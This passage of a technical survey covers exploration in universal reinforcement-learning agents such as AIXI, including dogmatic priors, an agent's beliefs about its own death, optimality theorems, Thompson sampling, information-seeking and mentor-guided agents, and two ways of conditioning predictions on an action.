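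The theorem does not show that AIXI usually fails. The bad environment has to change after the step at which AIXI stops exploring. Specifying that step takes information, so AIXI considers such a change unlikely, and in most environments it would be right. The standard is also very hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy meets its strictest version in every computable environment. Some agents designed to explore do meet weaker versions that AIXI does not.

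### Dogmatic priors

A bad prior can do much more damage than the good enough effect. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish, by choosing the universal machine. They call the resulting prior dogmatic. The construction has five steps.

1. Choose a universal mixture $\xi$, a computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.01.
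2. Define an environment $\nu$ that gives the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent acts according to $\pi$. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".
3. Form the new mixture $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It still gives every computable environment some weight, because $\xi$ does, so it is also universal.
4. Let the agent follow $\pi$. Its observations have the same probability under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ is always 1/1.01, or about 99%.
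5. Compare the next actions. A deviation is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, just under 0.01. Following $\pi$ is worth as much under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. As long as this is more than $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal action.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and that $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior can keep following $\pi$ and earn 1/3 per step on average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. In a bandit problem, it can stay on any arm that gives some reward. The agent predicts its own rewards correctly throughout, as the convergence theorem implies, but it never learns that hell does not exist.

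Such a machine can be close to an ordinary one by the usual measure of distance between machines, so it is hard to dismiss as unnatural. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to imitate the original machine, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Seven bits have little effect on a Solomonoff inductor's predictions of the stream it observes, but they can determine whether AIXI performs well or follows $\pi$ for its whole lifetime. The original machine needs a description of $\pi$ to imitate the new one, but that can also be short, as with "always pull the first arm". Requiring two machines to have short translations into each other would therefore not exclude this prior, and it would also leave open which machine to start from.

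Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Its universal machine reads $m$ random bits before it runs a program, and each bit determines whether to flip the agent's action at one step. They assume two possible actions, but the idea works for more. The environment therefore receives random actions, whatever the agent does. Even if a lamp has lit up a thousand times exactly when the agent pressed a button, the flip at the next step is a new random bit, so the agent expects the same result whether or not it presses. All policies seem equally good to it for its entire life. The prior depends on $m$, and the machine's shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, so an agent with a much longer life could recover.

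These priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the maximum score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. But a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a test with a different universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a standard of intelligence only relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

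An AIXI that cares only about its next reward is an exception, and does succeed at predicting sequences. In rounds where $\pi$ guesses wrong, it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, so it has almost nothing to lose by deviating. Once it deviates and gets a reward, it has refuted $\nu$. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the rewards from later rounds in which $\pi$ guesses right. It will not risk them by deviating, so the dogma stays in place.

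### What an agent believes about its own death

An agent cannot observe some branches because it does not survive them. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) model these branches with AIXI's existing mathematics. The environments in AIXI's mixture are semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. A dead agent receives no more observations, and because it acts only in response to observations, it never acts again. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0.

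Suppose the true environment carries a 1% risk of death at every step, and an alternative environment is identical except that it is safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favor of the risky environment by 0.99, so after 500 steps the odds have fallen by a factor of about 150. If the agent initially considered both environments equally likely, it now estimates the risk of dying at the next step at about 0.0065%, while the true risk is still 1%. The agent cannot correct this estimate, because only its death could raise the odds and it cannot learn from its own death.

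Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk, for the actions it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk is. If the risk stays at 1%, the agent will certainly die at some point, so this limit means little. On-policy value convergence does not help this agent either, because it concerns histories that go on forever. The error over the first 500 steps is more important.

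AIXI's beliefs about fatal actions that it avoids do not change in this way. In another of the paper's examples, one action is perfectly safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience gives it no evidence about whether the jump would kill it. It can become certain that it will never die and still believe that it would die if it jumped. This untested belief is true and keeps the agent alive, but an agent that wrongly believed that a harmless step was fatal would have the same evidence.

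Whether an agent tests such a belief can depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's decisions, but it can here because the missing probability, which represents death, always counts as a reward of 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will take a fatal action whenever one is available.

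### How far patience helps

Patience can lead an agent with a reasonable prior to explore. The two-arm agent, for example, tries the risky arm if $\gamma$ exceeds 7/8. An agent that becomes more patient with age will also try it. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $1/t^2$, the agent's planning horizon grows roughly in proportion to its age, so it pulls the safe arm fourteen times and then tests the risky arm at step 15.

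Hutter proved a general result of this kind in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). Define a policy's loss in an environment as the difference between the best expected total reward over $m$ steps and what the policy can expect to earn. Suppose that some policy has a loss of at most $\Delta$ in every environment in the mixture. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest weighted average loss of all policies, so

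$$w_\mu\,\text{loss}(\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\text{loss}(\nu)\;\le\;\Delta,$$

and its loss in the true environment is at most $\Delta/w_\mu$. In the two-arm problem, the policy "try the risky arm once, then use the better arm" never loses more than 0.5. If the arm pays 1, $w_\mu$ is 1/9, so the Bayesian agent loses at most 4.5, however long it lives. This is close to the actual worst case. An agent with a life of eight steps is indifferent about testing, and if it does not test, it loses 4.

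For AIXI, however, $1/w_\mu$ is $2^{K(\mu)}$. In an environment with a 100-bit description, the guarantee allows a loss of about $10^{30}$ times $\Delta$, while Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors for a process of the same complexity is about 69. A predictor that observes a stream corrects a low prior weight with one unit of loss per bit, but an agent may have to be exponentially patient before it chooses to observe the stream at all.

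The theorem also requires a single policy that does well in every environment in the mixture. Such a policy exists for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always return to any state. The agent can explore any of these environments while losing only a limited amount of reward, then use what it has learned. But even then, the horizon has to keep growing. Leike notes that with a fixed discount factor, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from exploring, and the two-arm agent with $\gamma=0.8$ shows that a quite moderate prior can do the same.

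No such policy exists when the environments can contain traps. The forum post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory* considers two environments in which the first move leads permanently to heaven or to hell, and the move that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by making that move, which it cannot undo. AIXI's mixture includes both environments, so Hutter's theorem does not apply to it.

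Patience does not weaken the dogmatic prior either. In the two-arm problem, an agent loses only one step's reward on a failed test, which becomes negligible as the horizon grows. If a deviation leads to hell, the agent loses all the reward it would have earned over its horizon, so the loss grows in proportion to the horizon. The prior does not have to be biased toward hell. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step and believes that an untried action is equally likely to lead to permanent heaven or permanent hell. It expects 0.5 per step from the action, so it leaves the action untried.

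The remaining hope is to choose a good prior. In the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant accepts that some universal priors are ridiculous but says there is a "fuzzy domain" of good ones. This is plausible, since few people would deliberately choose a prior that gives half its weight to a world where disobedience leads to hell. But nobody in the discussion defines which priors are good, and being universal is not enough to make a prior good.

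A more radical defense of the agent that stops exploring is that it is doing nothing wrong. It expects another test to do more harm than good, and an agent that tested everything would eventually test something fatal. A commenter makes roughly this argument in a discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asking why one should not prefer Bayes-optimal agents. The reply is that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. Knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal therefore tells us almost nothing about how much it will explore or what it will learn about the actions it has not taken.

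## Theorems on how much exploration makes untaken actions predictable

If an agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ at every step, its predictions become accurate for all actions, including those it doesn't take at a given step. This holds for any prior that gives the true environment nonzero weight, and the proof is short.

### The price of an untaken action

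Let $h$ be the history before step $t$, and let $e$ stand for the observation and reward that come next. For each action $a$, the error in the prediction of the agent's mixture $\xi$ is the relative entropy

$$d_t(a)=\sum_e \mu(e\mid h,a)\,\ln\frac{\mu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)},$$

which is defined whether or not the agent takes $a$. Now imagine an observer who knows the agent's policy $\pi$ and predicts the whole record of actions, observations and rewards, using $\xi$ for the environment. By the chain rule, the average relative entropies of the steps add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, as in Solomonoff's bound (again leaving out the constant). The observer makes no error about the actions, so only the environment's responses contribute:

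$$\sum_{t}\mathbf E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,d_t(a)\Big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

The error for each action counts in proportion to the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent never pulls an arm, the error for that arm has a weight of zero and can last forever. But if $\pi(a\mid h)$ is always at least $\varepsilon$, we can replace it with $\varepsilon$ and divide:

$$\sum_t \mathbf E\big[d_t(a)\big]\le \frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{\varepsilon}.$$

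With $K(\mu)=100$ bits and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is 6,931 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The same limit applies to the total error across all actions.

The two-arm agent shows that the factor $1/\varepsilon$ cannot be removed from the bound. If the agent pulls the risky arm with probability 0.01 at every step, and the arm pays 1, an outcome to which the agent gives a prior probability of 1/9, then the error for that arm is $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, at every step until the first pull. The first pull takes 100 steps on average, so the expected total error is 220 nats, which equals the bound.

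The expectation averages over the histories that the exploring agent produces in the true environment. For each history, the bound covers only what would happen if the agent took $a$ now, not the situation it would be in if it had behaved differently a thousand steps ago.

Each additional unusual action multiplies the error limit, because the agent has to make all the unusual choices in a row. With the same numbers, the limit is about 700,000 nats for a plan of two chosen actions and about 70 million for a plan of three. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an error limit with the same exponential growth for agents that pick a random action with probability $\tau$. For $m$ consecutive choices among $|\mathcal A|$ actions, that limit contains the factor $(|\mathcal A|/\tau)^m$.

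### Exploration that fades

An agent that keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 also keeps taking bad actions long after it has learned that they are bad. The obvious remedy is to let $\varepsilon$ shrink over time, but this weakens the guarantee. With a schedule $\varepsilon_t$, the bound becomes

$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t\,\mathbf E\big[d_t(a)\big]\le K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

If $\varepsilon_t=1/t^2$, the weights have a finite sum, and the errors can stay as large as they were at the start. If $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks more slowly, dividing by its latest value shows that the average error over the first $T$ steps is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/(T\varepsilon_T)$. For $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ and a 100-bit environment, this bound is $69/\sqrt T$, or 0.07 nats after a million steps. For $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, the bound is 69 nats for every $T$. The agent still explores infinitely often, so the expected error must come close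 to zero at some steps, but it need not stay there.

Even when the average error is small, errors can be large at rare moments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that exploring with probability $1/t$ can miss features of the environment that show up only at exponentially spaced times. If a feature is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one over an infinite life. The schedule $1/\sqrt t$ has the same problem at steps 4, 16, 64 and so on. Every schedule that tends to zero has this problem at some sequence of steps, so exploration can fade safely only if it depends on what the agent still does not know.

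### Strong and weak optimality

The theorems on agents that also seek reward use two versions of asymptotic optimality, introduced in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). The strong version requires that the gap between the policy's value and the best value still attainable tend to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time tend to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero.

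The proof that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments works for any computable discount function. In the first environment, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. When the agent begins a run of downs long enough to cover a quarter of its discounted future, its policy is worth at most 0.375. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$. The second environment is the same until $T$, but one such run after $T$ unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy has the same experiences in both environments, so it never unlocks this reward. It is worth at most 0.5, while always going down is worth at least 0.75.

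The argument resembles Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring, but it covers all deterministic policies, Bayesian or not. It does not work for an agent that randomizes, because the probability of a long run of downs can shrink toward zero while such runs still occur infinitely often. There is then no step $T$ after which the agent would be certain to miss a prize.

Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak standard in all deterministic computable environments if it discounts geometrically. The agent keeps a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step $t$, it also has a $1/t$ probability of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. On average, these bursts take up 100 to 200 of the first million steps.

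This is enough because the bursts keep getting longer. The true environment is on the list, so the agent changes its model only finitely often. Suppose it settled on a wrong model that led it to choose worse actions than the best available at a substantial share of steps. Infinitely many bursts would then begin at such steps, and in each one the agent would have some fixed chance of taking the truly best actions for long enough to refute the model.

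Greater patience can make the problem unsolvable. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. With this horizon, a reward that takes from step $t$ to step $2t$ to find can still matter, and an agent that keeps searching for such rewards spends a fixed share of its time searching. Nearly the same weights led the two-arm agent to test the risky arm, because patience makes it worthwhile to give up a little reward for information.

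### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that explores by sometimes acting on beliefs it considers unlikely. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future. Then it draws again. In the two-arm problem, it would draw the favorable environment with probability 1/9, so it would test the risky arm after nine draws on average, even with $\gamma=0.8$, where the Bayes-optimal agent never tests it.

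A dogmatic prior can delay this agent's exploration but cannot prevent it, because the true environment keeps a positive weight and the agent will eventually draw it. If the true environment has a 100-bit description and no other environment would lead the agent to run the same test, the agent needs around $2^{100}$ draws to run it.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value tends to zero in every environment of the class. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, and the discount function satisfies some mild conditions, the average reward lost per step tends to zero too. The agent does not meet the strong standard. In their counterexample, finding out whether a prize has become available takes two unrewarded steps, and the agent can never rule out that the prize will appear later. Each time it draws an environment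 with a prize, it commits to both steps. After the first step, its policy is worth less than turning back, by 0.045 if $\gamma=0.9$, and this happens infinitely often.

Thompson sampling can also explore far more than is sensible. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm and loses 10 in total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

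Yet it leaves some actions permanently unpredictable. For example, the two-arm problem could have a third arm that gives a reward of either 0 or 0.3. The safe arm gives 0.5 in every environment, so no environment's best policy ever uses the third arm. The agent never pulls it and never learns its reward. The agent loses no reward this way, so a theorem about optimal behavior cannot rule it out. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the method explores only policies that are optimal in some environment, and that in some environment classes this does not lead to correct off-policy predictions.

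### Agents that seek information

In 2013, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed an agent that ignores reward and chooses the policy with the largest expected information gain. Information gain is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after an experience and its beliefs before it. An experience that leaves the beliefs unchanged therefore has zero information gain, however surprising it is.

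This definition avoids a problem faced by agents that seek unpredictable observations. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration by John Aslanides, puts a source of random noise next to the agent's starting position in a grid. Two agents that seek entropy stay and watch the noise forever, while the agent that seeks information moves on, because the noise would not change its beliefs about the rest of the grid. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same weakness of entropy seekers in stochastic environments. In deterministic environments, only ignorance can make an observation unpredictable, so the two goals coincide.

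Information gain has a direct connection to predictions about untaken actions. For any plan $\alpha$ of $m$ steps,

$$\text{expected gain}(\alpha)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,D_m\big(\nu^\alpha\,\|\,\xi^\alpha\big),$$

where $D_m$ is the relative entropy between what $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict for those steps if the agent follows $\alpha$. The right-hand side is the average error of the mixture over all the environments that might be true. Once no plan promises much information, the mixture must therefore be nearly right about the outcome of every plan, provided that the true environment keeps a substantial weight.

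The information the agent expects to gain from exploring must eventually shrink, because the expected total cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. In the two-arm problem that entropy is 0.35 nats, and a single pull of the risky arm yields all of it. Leike and colleagues credit Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter with proving that this kind of exploration achieves correct off-policy prediction.

An agent that only gathers information does not try to earn reward. BayesExp, which is due to Lattimore and also appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, normally maximizes reward, but whenever the expected information gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, it explores for a whole horizon. BayesExp is weakly optimal in stochastic environments too, if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

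*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for "inquisitive", the first agent known to meet the strong standard in such environments. At each step, Inq considers the most informative expeditions of every length $m$, including those it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward.

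Inq never commits to an expedition but decides at each step whether to continue. In a three-step expedition, it takes each step with a probability of at most 1/36, so it completes the expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656 per attempt. Commitment kept Thompson sampling from meeting the strong standard. If Inq had to finish every expedition it began, its policy would have a low value at the start of each one, and this would happen infinitely often.

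The proof again uses the finite supply of information. If some expedition repeatedly had a substantial expected gain, Inq would complete it with at least a fixed probability each time and would gain infinitely much in total, which is impossible. The expected gain from every expedition therefore tends to zero, so for every $m$ and every $m$-step plan, the difference between the predicted and true probability of each outcome tends to zero with probability one. Inq can then pick the best plan, and its exploration tends to zero.

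This theorem comes closest, among those on these agents, to showing that beliefs about untaken actions become correct. It covers every plan of fixed length that starts from the history the agent has reached. The errors are absolute differences, so the agent can still be badly wrong about what follows a rare response to one of its plans. The theorem requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing and a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by making Solomonoff's weights fall slightly faster. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard.

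The theorem also does not establish how long this takes. The proof bounds total exploration by a quantity divided by the prior weight of the true environment, so the bound grows exponentially with $K(\mu)$, like Hutter's bound for patient agents. The bound for an agent with a fixed $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $K(\mu)$.

### Exploring at a constant rate

A simpler option is to keep exploring at a constant rate and accept a small permanent loss. Kim and Lee prove that this works for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts the future reward each action would bring if it behaved as usual afterward. It acts at random with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction. For any tolerance, there are settings that eventually keep AIQI's value within that tolerance of the best attainable value.

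The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the hypotheses AIQI mixes include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on AIQI's own behavior. Kim and Lee satisfy this assumption by giving the predictor access to a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can call the oracle.

The proof requires much more accurate predictions for longer departures. With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, $\tau$ can be at most 0.001, and the proof has to cover departures of almost 40 steps. The error grows by a factor of 2,000 with each step, so predictions of the actual stream must have an error below $10^{-120}$. Convergence guarantees that AIQI will eventually reach this accuracy, but it would take too long to be practical. AIQI may do well much sooner, since the proof allows for the worst case at every step.

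AIQI also learns something narrower about an untaken action than a prediction of what the world would do. If it learns from a history that another policy produced, it learns how good each action is when that policy chooses the later actions. Kim and Lee construct cases in which AIQI then performs badly forever, although some policy would come to act optimally on the same histories. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI succeeds whenever such a policy exists.

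### Traps

Exploration loses much of its value where mistakes can be permanent. Suppose one action is fatal and the agent takes it with probability 0.01 at every step, so it survives for 100 steps on average. The limit of 6,931 nats then averages 69 nats per step, which is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The bound therefore allows the agent to be about as wrong as its prior permits throughout its life.

More sophisticated exploration does not solve this. In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly optimal agent has to try everything, under the "No Heaven" assumption that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings its value arbitrarily close to the maximum. Suppose the agent carried out some computable plan of $m$ steps only $n$ times in a recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Another computable environment could match the true one until the agent carried out the plan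 there once more, then give the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would miss this reward, so it would not be strongly optimal. It must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often in every such situation.

If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The theorem is that every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually has no recognizable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated". An agent in the physical world would have to lose a great deal of ability to become unable to destroy itself. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents in situations that recur at a steady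 rate. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if there is a heaven.

None of this counts as a failure under the definitions of optimality, which compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0, all policies are equally good, so an agent that kills itself at the first step meets the strong standard.

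Given this result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI tends to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could not settle the question, but he thought he probably couldn't fly and never tried, whereas a strongly optimal agent would have had to jump.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can avoid this fate if someone who already knows the dangers explores on its behalf. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the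 mentor's true policy, that its priors have finite entropy, and that its horizon stays bounded.

In an experiment with Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid, many cells held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

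Mentee's predictions become correct for the mentor's policy and for its own, but the theorem does not cover policies that neither would follow. Mentee is also not guaranteed to be safe when it acts on its own, because it can overestimate the value of an action that the mentor would avoid.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves a stronger result for a much smaller class of environments. The agent has finitely many hypotheses about an environment with finitely many states and actions, and it can delegate any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. This requires little skill, since even an advisor who acts at random would qualify in a bandit problem, which has no traps. The agent acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still entertains, the advisor might take the same action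 in the same state.

Making the horizon 10,000 times longer reduces Kosoy's bound on the average loss to a tenth and increases the bound on the number of delegations only tenfold. But the bound on the loss also has a factor equal to the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses this factor is about 32,000, so even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would be vacuous for horizons shorter than about $10^{18}$ steps. The agent also has to know its discount factor in advance. If the advisor never takes some harmless action, the agent cannot establish that the action is safe and never tries it.

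Some assumption about the mentor is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either keep querying the mentor at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, an algorithm's query rate and its shortfall relative to the mentor can both tend to zero as the horizon grows.

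Catastrophes also call for a stricter measure of success. Learning theory usually requires only that the total loss grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If the loss in each round is an added risk of catastrophe, a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds would count as good performance but make survival practically impossible. Even a total of 1, spread evenly over those rounds, leaves a 37% chance of survival. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

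### Pessimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with an agent that deliberately avoids novelty. At each step, the agent collects its most probable environments until they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. It tends to defer to the mentor when a randomly drawn guess about the mentor and the world suggests that the mentor could do much better.

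As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its query rate tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent can be made to respect precedent. For any event in a chosen complexity class, some $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause the event, even if the designers cannot specify the event formally.

This guarantee makes useful the same idea as the hell in the dogmatic prior. The agent's hypotheses can include a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until the event first happens and gives reward 0 from then on. Until the event happens, no observation can lower the twin's weight relative to that of the true environment. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent considers the twin, so causing the event looks disastrous to the agent.

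The theorems require that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. Without this minimum, the agent's worst-case value could repeatedly be 0, and it would defer to the mentor each time. The full calculation is intractable.

A pessimistic agent gives up the knowledge that the other agents gain by exploring. In the two-arm problem with $\beta=0.95$, its worst case always includes the environment in which the risky arm gives no reward, so it never pulls that arm on its own. If the mentor never pulls it either, the agent still assigns probability 1/9 to the favorable environment at the end of its life.

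## Formal comparisons of two ways to condition on an action

By design, AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence about its environment. A predictor can instead receive actions and observations as a single stream and predict both, so that an action changes its beliefs about whatever produced the stream. The two designs can give very different probabilities for the result of the same untried action, and neither is right in every situation.

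### Actions as inputs and actions as data

A hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a chronological semimeasure. This is a function $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ that gives the probability of the percepts $e_1\dots e_t$ (a percept is an observation together with a reward) if the agent takes the actions $a_1\dots a_t$. It has to satisfy

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;\sum_{e_{t+1}}\nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

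for every next action $a_{t+1}$. That action does not appear on the left, so it cannot affect the probabilities of earlier percepts, which explains the word "chronological". As with $M$, the inequality leaves room for programs that stop printing.

Such a function gives a probability distribution over histories only when combined with a policy, which supplies probabilities for the actions. For example, if an environment copies the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1, the percept that matches the action has probability 1 in both cases. Without a policy, the function's values over all one-round histories therefore add up to 2.

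AIXI's mixture is a weighted sum of chronological semimeasures. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is proportional to $w_\nu\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$, so an unusual action does not reduce a hypothesis's weight.

The obvious alternative is to apply $M$ to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$. Researchers had usually assumed that an agent built this way would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyze the design and call the agent that plans with it joint AIXI. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, its probability for the percept $e$ is $M(hae)/M(ha)$, and the weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ at that moment is

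$$w_\nu(ha)=\frac{w_\nu\,\nu(ha)}{M(ha)}.$$

Now $\nu(ha)$ includes the probability that $\nu$ gave to every action so far, including $a$.

The two designs agree if the prior treats policy and environment as independent. Each joint hypothesis then pairs a policy with an environment, and its weight is the product of their separate weights. An unusual action shifts weight only among the policies, so the predicted percepts are the same as in the action-conditional mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves this and shows that Solomonoff's prior never has this form. A joint hypothesis in which the agent resembles something in its environment has a shorter description than one in which the two are unrelated, so it gets extra weight.

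### A rare action under two hypotheses

Two joint hypotheses illustrate how far apart the predictions can be. Under A, the agent takes an unusual action with probability 0.0001 in any round, and the action yields a reward. Under B, the agent takes it with probability 0.1, and it yields no reward. The current weights are 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B.

An action-conditional predictor with these weights gives payment a probability of 0.99. The joint predictor first updates on the action:

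$$\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.1}=\frac{0.000099}{0.001099}\approx0.09.$$

The action is a thousand times more probable under B than under A, so it turns odds of 99 to 1 for A into odds of about 10 to 1 for B.

This effect can occur even when the association between policy and environment is weak on average. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures the association as mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing the policy gives about the environment. In this example the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because A was nearly certain to begin with.

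The correct prediction depends on where the action comes from. If we watch a million rounds by agents that fit A or B in these proportions, we should see the action about 99 times from type A agents and 1,000 times from type B agents, so 9% is correct. If an experimenter instead forces the action after a coin flip, the flip is unrelated to the payoff, so 99% is correct. An agent that chooses by calculating expected reward fits neither description, because neither hypothesis includes that calculation.

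The joint predictor also learns from rounds in which the agent does not take the action. Such a round has probability 0.9999 under A and 0.9 under B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 1.11. After 22 of these rounds, the probability of payment given the action rises from 9% to 50%, and after 100 it is 99.97%. If the usual action has the same results under both hypotheses, the action-conditional predictor stays at 99%.

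This can make an agent behave oddly. Suppose the unusual action gives a reward of 1, the usual one always gives 0.5, and the agent cares only about the next reward. With the joint predictor, the agent avoids the unusual action for 22 rounds, then tries it in the 23rd only because it had not tried it before. With the action-conditional predictor, it tries the unusual action immediately. Either way, a single trial shows whether A or B is true.

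With $M$ in place of two hypotheses, the joint predictor has a further weakness. Suppose an environment copies the agent's action, and the agent tried both actions for a thousand rounds but has picked only 0 since. In round $n$ it considers picking 1. In AIXI's mixture, the environment "copy, except in round $n$" has about $2^{-K(n)}$ times the weight of "copy", or one part in 500 million for a typical $n$ near a million. But in $M$ the $K(n)$ bits cancel, as they do after a break in a run of ones, so the wrong reply, 0, keeps a roughly constant share of the weight however long the run of zeros. AIXI's mixture does not become certain of the right reply either, because the exception "answer 0 to any 1 that follows a long run of zeros" has a short description in both designs.

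### Seeing and doing

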